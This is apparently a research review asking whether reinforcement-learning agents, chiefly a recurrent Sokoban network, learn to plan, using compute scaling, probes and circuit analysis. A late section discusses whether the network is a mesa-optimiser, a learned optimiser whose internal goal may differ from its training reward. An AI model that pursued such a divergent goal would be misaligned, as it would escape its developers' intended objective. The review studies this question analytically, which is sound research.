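Better performance with more compute doesn't prove that a network plans, because other procedures may improve in the same way. The improvement can still be evidence of planning, but its strength depends on how often networks that don't plan also improve. Suppose a network is as likely to plan as not, and 90% of planning networks would improve with more compute. An improvement then raises the odds of planning to 18 to 1 if 5% of other networks would also improve, but only to 3 to 2 if 60% would.

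In their survey, Moerland and colleagues accept a mild form of the argument. They write that the DRC has to find both a model and a planning procedure itself, and they count its better test performance with a larger computational budget among the characteristics of planning. They also warn that a learned planner may exploit peculiarities of its task and fail on others, and that training on many tasks takes a lot of computation and can be unstable. These caveats concern how useful a learned planner would be, not whether the DRC has learned one. Bush and colleagues treat that as an open question at the start of their study, since complex learned heuristics might produce the same behaviour.

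### Three kinds of curve

Researchers plot performance against compute in three ways, which are easy to confuse:

| What the researchers vary | Example | What else differs along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| The number of cycles in training and testing, with a separate network for each number | The agents of Ghugare and colleagues | The weights, and often the experience the agents learned from |
| The number of cycles that one trained network runs on each input | The language model Huginn on word problems | Nothing |
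| The number of thinking steps that one trained agent gets before its first move | The DRC on medium Sokoban levels | How much the agent has computed before it can change the board |

When every point on the curve is a different network, the second premise is false. Training with more cycles may have produced better weights, which would improve performance even with a single cycle at test time, as happened with HRM on ARC-AGI. Only a test that varies the number of cycles while keeping the weights fixed can show that the cycles at test time matter.

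Thinking steps don't change the weights, but they add all the extra computation at one point. Six thinking steps give a DRC(3,3) 18 extra cycles, only a tenth of the 180 it already uses on a level that takes 60 moves. Those 18 cycles might help less if they were spread over the whole level. We can't tell from the 2019 test, because Guez and colleagues put all the thinking steps at the start.

### Four rival explanations

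A DRC begins each level with an empty hidden state and may need several cycles to fill it with anything useful. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to read the network's plan, they left out the first five moves of every level because the plan was still forming. The network may therefore choose its first moves before its hidden state is useful, and thinking steps would give it time to fill that state, whatever it computes afterwards. An empty state can't be the whole explanation, because the flat LSTM in the 2019 study also started with one and gained nothing from extra time.

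As a control, researchers could delay the thinking steps until the middle of a level, just before a push that can't be undone. The network's state would have been full for many moves by then, so a network that only needed time to settle wouldn't improve. A gain would therefore be evidence against the settling explanation. The absence of a gain would be inconclusive, because a planner might already have finished its plan.

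Extra cycles also increase the network's effective depth. This lets a distant wall affect the DRC's first move, and it is the only reason the maze-marking rule improves with more cycles. The usual control is a network of the same depth without repeated layers. Comparing the two shows whether repetition is better than depth alone, but not whether either network plans.

Two sets of levels would be more informative. In the first, the solutions would be long, but each box would have only one sensible route and the order of the boxes wouldn't matter. In the second, the distances would be short, but only one of several plausible orders would work. If thinking steps helped only on the first set, depth would be the better explanation. If they also helped on the second, the network would more likely be working out the consequences of moves.

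The existing evidence fits depth slightly better. Thinking steps helped more on levels with longer optimal solutions. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no correlation between thinking time and the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. They infer that the DRC works differently from A*, although it might search with other heuristics.

A third possibility is that extra cycles help during training, either by making a good procedure easier to find or by helping an agent collect better experience. This affects only curves that compare separately trained networks, so researchers can control for it by training one network and varying its number of cycles at test. To find out how the cycles help, they can also train networks with different numbers of cycles on the same experience.

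Thinking steps may also prevent premature moves. On levels where placing the first box can block the rest of the solution, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network without thinking steps put its first box on a target about four steps too early. Six thinking steps prevented this mistake.

Delay alone can't produce the gain. If the hidden state were frozen during the thinking steps, the network would have the same board and the same state afterwards, so it would play as if there had been no delay. But the extra computation may only let the network recognise a fatal push before making it, instead of a few moves later. Any procedure that takes several cycles to recognise a bad push would benefit, including pattern matching.

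Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network also forms a more complete solution during the extra time, because even without thinking steps it places its first box after more than six moves on average. This is weak evidence, since a box usually needs several pushes to reach a target and an early push may be fatal. A better control would use levels that the network solves both with and without thinking steps. It makes no fatal moves on these levels, so avoiding them can't explain any improvement. If thinking steps still shortened its solutions, they would be doing more than preventing fatal moves, although greater depth might have the same effect.

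### Better policies in a task with no future

Ghugare and colleagues give the clearest proof that compute can be valuable without planning. They prove that a larger time budget can allow an arbitrarily better policy, using a task that lasts a single step, in which the agent reads a string of bits and answers 0 or 1.

Each string contains the description of a computer program, then a 1, then a row of zeros. The correct answer comes from running that program on the whole string for a limited time. If the program outputs an answer in time, the correct answer is the opposite of that output. Otherwise, it is 0.

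Any policy with the smaller time budget is itself such a program. When it receives a long enough string that contains its own description, its answer is wrong, because the correct answer is the opposite of the described program's answer. A policy with the larger budget can run the described program to the end and reverse its answer. The theorem caps the length of programs, so there are finitely many descriptions, and each policy with the smaller budget receives its own with some fixed probability. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer can therefore make that policy's average return arbitrarily low.

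The agent acts only once, so it has no sequence of actions to plan. The second theorem covers episodes with many steps, but the correct answer at each step still depends only on the current string, so an agent can compute each answer correctly without looking ahead.

The tasks in these proofs are artificial. In their experiments, Ghugare and colleagues used a small gated network, the interpolation recurrent unit. With x for the input and c for the state, which starts at zero, each cycle computes:

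f = σ(F[x, tanh(c)])

g = tanh(G[x, tanh(c)])

new c = f ∘ c + (1 − f) ∘ g

F and G are learned linear layers, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a state entry of 0.5, a proposal g of −1 and a gate f of 0.8, the new value is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The complete network also adds the previous state back after each cycle.

They compared this network, run for ten cycles, with a standard feedforward network of similar size and with a residual network. The box tasks resemble Sokoban, except that the agent picks the boxes up. In Lights Out, pressing a switch on a grid flips the switches next to it, and the agent has to produce a given pattern. The table shows success on the training tasks at the end of training:

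| Task | Recurrent, 10 cycles | Residual network | Feedforward network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four boxes, one out of place | 95.0% | 90.6% | 73.2% |
| Four boxes, two out of place | 98.9% | 82.5% | 64.3% |
| Four boxes, moved to a neighbouring quarter | 99.6% | 98.8% | 34.1% |
| Lights Out, 3 by 3 | 100.0% | 84.2% | 0.5% |
| Lights Out, 4 by 5 | 72.3% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The residual network had about five times as many parameters as the recurrent one and did about twice as much computation, so compute alone can't explain the results. Ghugare and colleagues think the recurrent network suits tasks whose solution repeats a fixed computation.

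Lights Out, where the gap is largest, is such a task, and it can be solved without look-ahead. A press flips the same switches whatever the agent has pressed before, so the order of presses doesn't matter and two presses of the same switch cancel out. A solution is therefore a set of switches to press, which we can find by solving one linear equation per switch in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A network could learn to do something like this without comparing sequences of presses, and the scores don't show whether it did.

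Going from one cycle to ten raised success up to tenfold on the hardest box tasks and on some simulated robot tasks. Performance often peaked at five cycles, possibly because longer loops were harder to train, so the peak doesn't mean that the agents looked five steps ahead.

Ghugare and colleagues also measured when in an episode compute was most useful. They took a five-cycle agent and let a one-cycle agent make n of its moves. The value lost is:

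VoCₙ(s₀) = v₅(s₀) − (r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv₅(sₙ))

Here v₅ is the value of a position when the five-cycle agent plays on from it, and the one-cycle agent's n moves produce the rewards r and the position sₙ. The loss grew with n. It peaked in the first half of the episode and fell towards zero near the end. Ghugare and colleagues suggest that early decisions are difficult and crucial, and that a weak agent may get into positions from which it can't recover. This fits the rash-moves explanation, since an agent that only judged early positions better would produce the same curve.

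In another experiment, one agent played while a second, passive agent trained on the data that the first collected. The largest improvement came when the passive agent ran five cycles, even though the active agent ran only one and played badly. The one-cycle agent's data therefore contained nearly everything needed to train a much better agent. In the reverse case, a one-cycle passive agent that learned from a five-cycle agent's data did worse than a one-cycle agent that learned from its own data.

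Better exploration therefore explains little of the gain. Ghugare and colleagues conclude that most of it comes from greater expressivity, meaning that a network with more cycles can represent better policies. A better policy might contain a planning procedure or a more accurate set of reactions, and the experiment can't show which.

The type of layer also affected performance. An LSTM did slightly better than the interpolation unit for the same number of cycles, but a repeated residual block without gates didn't get the same benefit. Gates make a loop easier to train, so the slope of a compute curve partly reflects how well training went.

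### Thinking as a switch between habits

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) studies agents that choose whether to think. Each agent has a thought state in addition to the state of its environment. At every step, it takes either an ordinary action or a thought action, which changes only the thought state and earns no reward.

The best possible policy provably never thinks. Thinking for k steps before acting multiplies an agent's later rewards by γᵏ, so the agent would do better to take the same action at once. But thinking can increase the agent's expected return while it is still learning. Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent's best ordinary action is worth 0.6, and it could get 0.8 from the same position if it were in another thought state. Switching to that thought state first is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so training will favour switching.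 This can only happen if the agent already behaves better in the other thought state.

In one example, an agent stands in a row of ten squares with the goal at the right end. It always walks left in one thought state and right in the other. After one round of improvement, it learns to switch thought states and then walk to the goal. After four rounds, it goes straight to the goal from nearby squares but still switches thought states first when it is far away, and after ten rounds it no longer switches at all.

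This agent makes better decisions when it thinks, although it never predicts the result of a move. Thinking only switches it from a bad policy to a good one. Hanna and Corrado prove that when training favours several thoughts in a row, each thought leads to a higher value than the one before. Performance can then rise with every thinking step, as in a planner, without any look-ahead.

A test of this idea used a 5 by 5 grid. An agent first learned by imitation to walk to the lower right corner after the signal A and to the upper left corner after B. It then had to visit both corners in that order, with a reward only at the end. An agent that could produce the signals itself learned this task much faster than one that couldn't. It produced A, walked to the first corner, produced B and walked to the second. Agents without the earlier training learned nothing, whether or not they could produce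 signals. The agent that had the training but couldn't produce signals still learned slowly, partly because two or three moves down could trigger the habit of walking to the lower right corner.

Hanna and Corrado also asked language models to add five four-digit numbers. Qwen2.5-7B was right 5% of the time when it answered directly and 96% of the time when the prompt first worked through the sum. This comparison violates the second premise, because the researchers wrote the correct partial sums into the prompt and left only the last addition to the model. The result shows that good intermediate steps would help the model, but not that the model would produce them itself.

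The theory assumes that rewards are never negative, since an agent might otherwise pause only to postpone a loss. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 counts as 0.9 after one pause and as 0.35 after ten. An agent that learns to pause may therefore not be using the time to compute.

Ghugare and colleagues object that compute can be valuable without earlier training on many tasks, as their theorem shows. The two results are compatible because Hanna and Corrado study thoughts that the agent chooses, while Ghugare and colleagues study computation inside the policy. The proof that the best policy never thinks also assumes that a policy can immediately produce the right action in every state, which may be impossible with limited computing time.

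### A check with programs that certainly plan

If more compute reliably helps planners, it should help programs that contain an explicit search. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested this with MuZero, a DeepMind program that runs Monte Carlo tree search on a learned model. They trained versions that used deep search for different purposes on eight tasks, including Sokoban, Go on a 9 by 9 board and simulated robot control. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is that of the full program:

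| What the agent used deep search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% |
| Computing the targets it learned from | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing moves at test | 100% |

The agent kept about four fifths of the gain from search even when it didn't search at test time. Someone who compared only the weakest and strongest versions could therefore wrongly conclude that looking ahead during play produced most of the gain.

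Hamrick and colleagues then gave trained agents up to 625 simulations per move, compared with between 10 and 50 in training. Scores rose slightly in Sokoban and one control task but fell in a simplified Pac-Man. Across the tasks, the median score with 625 simulations was 4.7 points lower than with the usual number, possibly because errors in the learned model add up.

Replacing the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every move in turn, made performance collapse, even with a perfect simulator of the game. The value function had learned mostly from moves that the policy tends to make, so its estimates for other moves were less reliable. A search that examines every move is more likely to find and play one that the value function greatly overestimates.

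More planning per move can also lower performance, because it can leave a program with less experience to learn from. In *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (2020), Moerland, Deichler and colleagues trained an AlphaZero-style program with a perfect model on three control tasks, keeping the total computing time fixed. The program did best with 8, 32 and 32 simulations per move, respectively, and worse with either more or fewer. On a car-driving task, it completed 750 training episodes with 16 simulations per move but only 93 with 128.

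Even when more search helps a planner, the performance curve may not show which part of the planner is responsible for the gain. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) examined two systems that plan from images. A learned model predicts a numerical summary of the image that a sequence of actions would lead to. The planner scores each sequence by how close this summary is to that of a goal image. It samples many sequences, keeps those with the best scores, samples new ones around them, and repeats. It then carries out the average of the best sequences.

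On Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, one of the systems succeeded in 12.5% of episodes with five rounds of 64 sequences and in 67.4% with 30 rounds of 300. The model and the score were the same in both cases, so the large gain came from test-time compute, in a system that certainly plans.

It would be natural to conclude that the score is good at picking the right sequence. To check, Zhang and Li carried out every sequence from the final round in a copy of the environment:

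| Task and search | Some final sequence succeeds | Best-scored sequence succeeds | Random final sequence succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, small | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% |
| Push-T, large | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| PointMaze, small | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% |
| PointMaze, large | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% |

After the large search, the sequence with the best score was no better than one picked at random. The score had guided the earlier rounds towards better sequences, but by the end it could hardly distinguish between those that remained. In PointMaze, where the agent steers a ball through a maze, a successful sequence was often available but didn't have the best score.

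The same study shows that a gain from new information can easily be mistaken for a gain from compute. When the planner could observe the result of its first actions and plan again, its success on PointMaze with the small search rose from 61.8% to 89.6%. This took only 1,920 scored sequences, while a single plan from the large search took 9,000 and succeeded in 77.1% of episodes. On Push-T, however, when Zhang and Li matched the total amount of search, a single plan succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes and repeated planning in only 52. Sokoban avoids most of this problem because the whole board is visible from the start and every move has a predictable result.

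### Planning without a gain from compute

A network can also plan and still gain nothing from extra time. It may finish its plan within its usual number of cycles, or its evaluations may be so unreliable that considering more plans doesn't improve its choices. If it was trained with a fixed number of cycles, it may lose a good plan when it runs for longer.

The gain from thinking time can shrink as a network gets better. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit of eight thinking steps throughout the training of their DRC. The benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then kept growing on hard levels but declined on medium ones, probably because the network was learning to solve more medium levels without extra time. The gain is therefore a poor measure of how much a network plans, since it would imply that this network was learning to plan both more and less at the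 same time.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that a residual network that plays Sokoban represents a plan in its activations, and that editing this plan changes what the network does. Thinking steps can't improve this network's play, because it carries nothing over between moves.

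## What is found inside the Sokoban network

Gains from thinking time aren't enough to show whether the DRC plans, so researchers have looked for a plan in its hidden state. Bush and colleagues studied a DRC(3,3) trained for 250 million moves. Taufeeque and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, trained theirs for two billion moves and described it in two studies from 2024 and 2025. All three papers share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, so they are not fully independent, but the two groups trained separate networks and tested them on different levels.

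### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network made of convolutions would store its plan square by square. For every square of the board, they asked two questions whose answers only become clear later in the level:

- From which direction will the player next step onto this square?
- In which direction will the player next push a box off this square?

The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. After the player steps onto a square, the correct answer becomes the one for the next visit, or never if there is no next visit.

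The researchers recorded the network's activations on 3,000 levels and trained the small probes mentioned earlier to answer these questions from the 32 memory values that one layer keeps for a single square. These probes did far better than probes that read the board instead. Access to the eight surrounding squares greatly improved the board probes but barely improved the ones that read the network's state, so the network seems to keep the plan for each square at that square.

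Drawn on the board as arrows, the answers usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though an arrow is sometimes missing.

In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes on hard levels. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if most of a probe's arrows are right and it misses few real ones. The score was 86.4% for box pushes and 72.3% for the player's movements. The box probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. For comparison, the median solution to an ordinary training level takes 30 steps.

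### Editing the plan

A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use. To test whether the arrows guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then edited the network's memory g at selected squares:

g ← g + w

Here w is the list of weights that a probe uses to detect a particular answer. The researchers added the pattern for "never" along the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They used 25 designs of each type and made eight versions of each by rotating and reflecting it. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route:

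| Layer edited | Player walks the long route | Player pushes a box along the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% |

Random edits of the same size also worked surprisingly often for walking routes, about 30% of the time on average. The contrast is clearest for box routes in layer 3, where random edits succeeded only 4.1% of the time. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the arrows elsewhere on the board also changed to fit the long route, so the edit changed the plan as well as the next move.

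These levels were simple, and the researchers repeated the "never" edit at every move. Taufeeque and colleagues set a harder test in 2024, using 24,000 positions from hard levels and a more precise edit:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

The edit raises the probe's reading, h·p, to α if it is lower and otherwise changes nothing. If α is 30, for example, a reading of 4 becomes 30. Editing the arrow for a box changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The success rate was 82.5% when the researchers tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious deadlock. Edits to the player's arrows worked much less often, in 7.1% and 20.7% of cases by the same two measures.

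Edits often failed when they would have pushed a box against a wall that the box later had to leave. If the researchers stopped editing after a few moves, the network usually returned to a better plan. The network may have been correcting a bad plan, but Taufeeque and colleagues point out that they had edited only one square at a time, so the rest of the state still contained the old plan.

The DRC therefore has a causally represented plan, which is the second of the four claims that extra compute might support. It's less clear whether that plan explains why the network does better with more thinking time.

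### What thinking steps do to the plan

Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 extra cycles, at the start of 1,000 levels and read the plan after every cycle. The plan's F1 score rose over the cycles. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, the plan also grew longer, with chains of arrows reaching further from the boxes.

The probes are scored against the agent's own later moves, so their F1 score would rise even if the agent gradually settled on a bad route and then followed it. But six thinking steps also raised the share of medium levels solved by 4.7 percentage points, so the plans it settles on must be better on average.

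Bush and colleagues also examined the network after every million moves during the first 50 million moves of training. They compared how well probes could read its plan with how many extra medium levels it solved when given five thinking steps. The two were strongly correlated, and the network benefited reliably from extra time only once its plan was easy to read. We would expect this if better plans produced the gain, but almost everything about a network improves early in training, so many other measurements would show a similar correlation. The correlation may also weaken later in training, since in Taufeeque and colleagues' network the gain on medium levels eventually shrank while its play kept improving.

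Holding the early plan fixed during the thinking steps, as suggested earlier, would be a more direct test.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The agent sometimes walks away from a square and comes back to it without touching a box. The agent loses 0.1 points per step and these round trips leave the puzzle unchanged, so training should discourage them. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 of them on medium levels and argue that the agent, which has no action for standing still, uses them to gain computing time.

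Most round trips started within the first five moves, when the plan is least complete. At the start of a round trip, the plan's F1 score averaged 51.1%, compared with 68.1% at the same point in other levels. During the trip, the score rose by 0.96 points per move, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. This difference is weak evidence on its own, because a worse plan has more room to improve.

Two experiments are more convincing. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early round trips. When the network was about to make a round trip of N moves, the researchers also tried giving it N thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of cases, the agent's next 30 moves were the same as they would have been after the round trip. Thinking steps could therefore largely replace the round trips, as expected if the agent only needed time.

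Taufeeque and colleagues then trained new agents that could stand still. The penalty for a move was still 0.1 points, while the penalty for standing still ranged from 0.05 to 0.1. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents did it, but the total number of steps they used for round trips and standing still stayed roughly constant. Navigation errors would not explain why the agents replaced round trips with standing still.

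The discount factor makes waiting at the start of every level not worthwhile, but waiting can help where a hasty push would make the level unsolvable. The round trips suggest that the agent learned to wait in some of these cases. Taufeeque and colleagues call the behaviour deliberate, but a probe for whether the agent was on a round trip had an F1 score of only 31.0%, against 12.8% for always answering yes. The network may have no separate signal for waiting, and instead wander when no planned push is strong enough to determine its next move.

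### How the circuit builds a plan

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues went beyond probes and traced how the network's weights build the plan. The hidden state has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel and sorted them into groups:

| Group | Channels | What a high value on a square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction |
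| Player movement | 10 | The player will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | A mixture of several directions |
| Next action, at the player's square | 4 | The player will move in this direction now |
| Next action, across the board | 4 | The same information, copied to every square |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly the locations of targets |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups are the 59 "path channels". Erasing what they carried over from the previous move cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the path channels directly controlled the agent better than editing through probes. The success rate was 86.3% with direct editing and 82.5% with probes for box movements, and 53.2% and 20.7% for player movements. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that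 merely correlate with the plan.

The network builds and uses a plan in six stages, which overlap in time:

1. **Starting routes.** Filters that read the board switch on path channels near the boxes, the player and the targets. A target, for example, activates the "right" channel on squares to its left, because a box pushed right from there would reach it.
2. **Extending routes.** If the "right" channel is active on a square, one set of weights activates it on the next square to the right, where the box would arrive. This extends a route forwards from a box. Another set activates it on the square to the left, which extends a route backwards from a target. Weaker connections between channels allow a route to turn, so it tends to go straight until something blocks it.
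3. **Stopping.** Walls, boxes and targets contribute negative values that cancel any further extension.
4. **Pruning.** A negative value at the end of a blocked route spreads back along it through the same weights that extended it. The route weakens, and another can take its place.
5. **Choosing.** On each square, the channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest remains active.
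6. **Acting.** The player-movement channels copy the box's route, shifted to the square from which the player has to push, and add a route from the player to the box. The next-action channels pick out the move at the player's current square and pass it to the network's final block.

Sometimes a square needs two arrows because two boxes will cross it in different directions. The network keeps separate channels for moves up to about ten steps ahead and for later ones. The suppression in stage 5 affects only the short-term channels, so a long-term channel can store the second push until the first is done. The suppression then ends, and the second push moves into the short-term channel.

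The weights in stage 2 encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of a model of Sokoban. The network was trained without a model of the game, so it must have learned this because it helped to earn reward.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the pruning stage on a 20 by 20 level. The route growing back from the target reached a junction, continued straight, then turned and hit a wall. Negative values then spread back to the junction, and the route switched to the other branch and reached the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network kept the blocked route and planned to push the box through the wall.

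The same edit was tested on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. It stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where a plan can also fade because a competing direction suppresses it. Changing only the signal that a route was blocked changed whether the network kept the route. This is evidence for the third claim, prediction of consequences, but only for the simplest consequence a push can have, which is being blocked by a wall.

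Four more networks with different random starting weights also had path channels and the weights that extend routes, and most showed clear competition between directions.

### A box with two equally good routes

One of Taufeeque and colleagues' examples shows most of these stages. In it, a box can reach its target by two equally long routes, down and then right or right and then down.

By the second cycle, both routes have begun to form, and the "down" and "right" channels have similar values at the box's square. Over the next few cycles, both routes grow forwards from the box and backwards from the target, turning where necessary. In the sixth cycle, at the end of the second environment step, the "down" channel wins at the box's square because it reinforces itself more strongly than the "right" channel does, which gives it a slight advantage. The route that starts downwards then stabilises,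 and the other fades.

A simplified calculation with invented weights shows how a small lead can decide the outcome. Suppose each channel's new value is 1.5 times its own old value minus the other channel's old value, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1:

| Cycle | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.675 | 0 |
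| 5 | 1 | 0 |

Both values fall at first, but the gap between them grows until "right" reaches zero, which lets "down" rise. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two channels in the real network, both routes stayed active.

### Where more time stops helping

The circuit explains why a few thinking steps help. On the 20 by 20 level, routes grew by seven to ten squares from both the box and the target during the first four moves. At that speed, most routes in the 8 by 8 playable area of an ordinary level would join within a few moves. This is consistent with six thinking steps helping and more than 16 bringing no further gain.

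It also explains a case in which no amount of thinking time helps. The network's final block accepts only 10 by 10 grids, so to test larger boards in their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with simple probes, which chose the same move as the original block about 78% of the time. The modified network solved some levels with three to four times the area of those in training. It solved one other level only when it had 128 thinking steps. They also built levels in which the agent has to push boxes through a long zig-zag corridor. The network solved these up to a size of 15 by 15 but failed on every larger one, however many thinking steps it had.

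The 2025 study found that a route's activation weakens as the route grows, and on a 40 by 40 board it faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the hidden-state update weights by 1.2 kept the signal strong enough for the network to solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 without further training. A factor of 1.4 could trap the plan in a loop and make other activations change chaotically.

The maze-marking rule doesn't have this problem, because every newly marked square gets the full value of 1. The DRC has learned to spread information in a similar way, but with a strength suited to small boards. Its strategy is therefore "scalable", as Guez and colleagues called it, only within a limited range.

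### Is it search?

Bush and colleagues think the network's planning resembles a parallel, bidirectional search, because it extends several routes at once from both boxes and targets. They also show cases in which it first plans an obvious but impossible route and then a longer one that works, or sends a box to a different target. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues gave three reasons for concluding, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the sense of generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the one with the highest value.

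The earlier study showed the network replacing one plan with another but did not find two plans in its state at the same time. A later study by the same researchers removed this objection, since both routes are visible in the two-path example.

Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for the value of each plan. A probe that read a layer's whole state explained at least 97.7% of the variance in the network's own value estimate. Probes that read one square at a time explained 41% to 79% and showed no separate values for different plans. The researchers suspect that the successful probe was counting the squares the player still had to cross, which almost determines the value.

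The network's thinking time did not track the number of positions that A\* search examined. This is weak evidence about whether the network searches. A\* examines complete board positions one after another, while the DRC extends many routes in the same cycle, so it could consider more alternatives without more time.

The 2025 study suggests why the value probes failed. The strength of a path channel doesn't measure future reward, though the study compares it to a value because targets raise it, obstacles lower it and the strongest route wins. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this with a box that could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's starting state, each with its last two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.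 In normal play, the network usually chooses short routes because they join up first, without comparing lengths.

Whether this counts as search depends on how strictly we define the term. The network represents competing routes, drops those that are blocked and selects one of the others. It evaluates routes only crudely, by whether and how strongly they connect a box to a target. We could reasonably call this a search for a passable route, but it isn't a search for the plan with the best predicted return.

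It is less clear how the network handles interactions between boxes. Finding a route for a single box is a maze problem, and Sokoban is hard mainly because moving one box can block another. In one level from the 2024 study, the agent without thinking steps moved a box so that another could no longer reach its target. With six thinking steps, it placed the boxes in an order that worked. Something in the network must be sensitive to order, but the circuit doesn't explain it. Taufeeque and colleagues say they can't explain how the network switches between boxes, or why moving the player or an obstacle slightly can change the chosen plan. They also built a level in which the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. Route-finding is the best-understood part of the network, but many of the levels on which thinking time helps depend on the order of the boxes.

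### The claim that the network is a mesa-optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues also claim that the DRC is a mesa-optimiser, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a learned system that itself pursues a goal by internal optimisation. Training already optimises the network's parameters for high reward. If the trained network also optimises for something, its goal may differ from the reward, and it could then pursue the wrong goal very effectively.

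The 2025 study presents the DRC as the first clear example of such a system that also acts in an environment. Its evidence is the planning circuit and the path strengths, which it treats as a learned value function. This function differs from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step, because the path strengths do not depend on the length of a route. The difference does little harm, since the network usually chooses short routes anyway.

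The claim is plausible if an optimiser only has to construct and revise plans that lead to some outcome. Bush and colleagues show the network forming sensible plans on levels with extra boxes and on levels where walls appear or disappear during play, so it isn't just repeating routes from training. But this definition of an optimiser is easy to meet. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about earlier work at FAR.AI, calls a maze network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points. It adds that the network's range of goals is too limited to make it very useful for studying more capable mesa-optimisers.

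It's also hard to separate the DRC's goal from its procedure. We could say that it values completing a route quickly more than a short route, or that it has no such preference and the choice is a side effect of how routes spread. The evidence fits both descriptions. In a level with two equally good paths, the agent walked three steps along one, came back and took the other, but an efficient optimiser wouldn't have turned back. *Pacing outside the box*, another FAR.AI post, calls the network a mesa-optimiser but cautions that it may not behave as a utility maximiser, an agent that consistently picks whatever scores highest on a fixed measure.

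So far, the DRC is a mesa-optimiser only in a weak sense. A stronger test would edit only the channels that mark targets, so that the network treated an empty square as a target. If the network then planned a new route and pushed a box to that square, this would show that researchers can change its representation of the goal separately from its planning procedure.

### Plans in networks that don't repeat their layers

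A network can have a plan without repeated cycles, as the residual network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied in 2024 does. A probe that read all its layers predicted box pushes with an F1 score of 84.5%, nearly as high as for the DRC. The plan improved from layer to layer, mostly in the early and middle layers, but not from move to move, because the network has to compute it again for each board. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a residual network, in a DRC that makes only one pass per move, and in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man.

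*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a larger network, from the leading chess program Leela Chess Zero. The program combines this network with tree search, but the paper studies the network alone. It is a transformer with 109 million parameters that keeps a list of numbers for every square of the board and runs each of its 15 different layers once before proposing a move.

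The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. Each has one winning line, which includes at least the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. For each puzzle, they changed the position slightly so that the best move was different. They then copied the network's values for a single square from the altered position into its computation for the original one. If this lowers the network's confidence in the correct move, the values on that square must have mattered.

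One important square was the destination of the player's following move, two half-moves after the move the network had to choose. Replacing that square's values in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to lowering it from 50% to about 37%.

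Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the square of that later move back to the square of the first move. In over 10% of puzzles, cutting this link had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Other components match the way a particular piece moves, and seem to compute what the piece could do from its future square. Blocking them had an effect of the same size in 60% of the puzzles with longer winning lines. A simple probe predicted the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

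This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, although it has no cycles to repeat and can't use extra thinking time. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined this with 609 puzzles that have an alternative line. Disturbing the squares in one line often switched the network's move to the other line, which suggests that it represents both. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh half-move. The results varied greatly with the type of position. For instance, the component that links the first and later moves mattered most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved.

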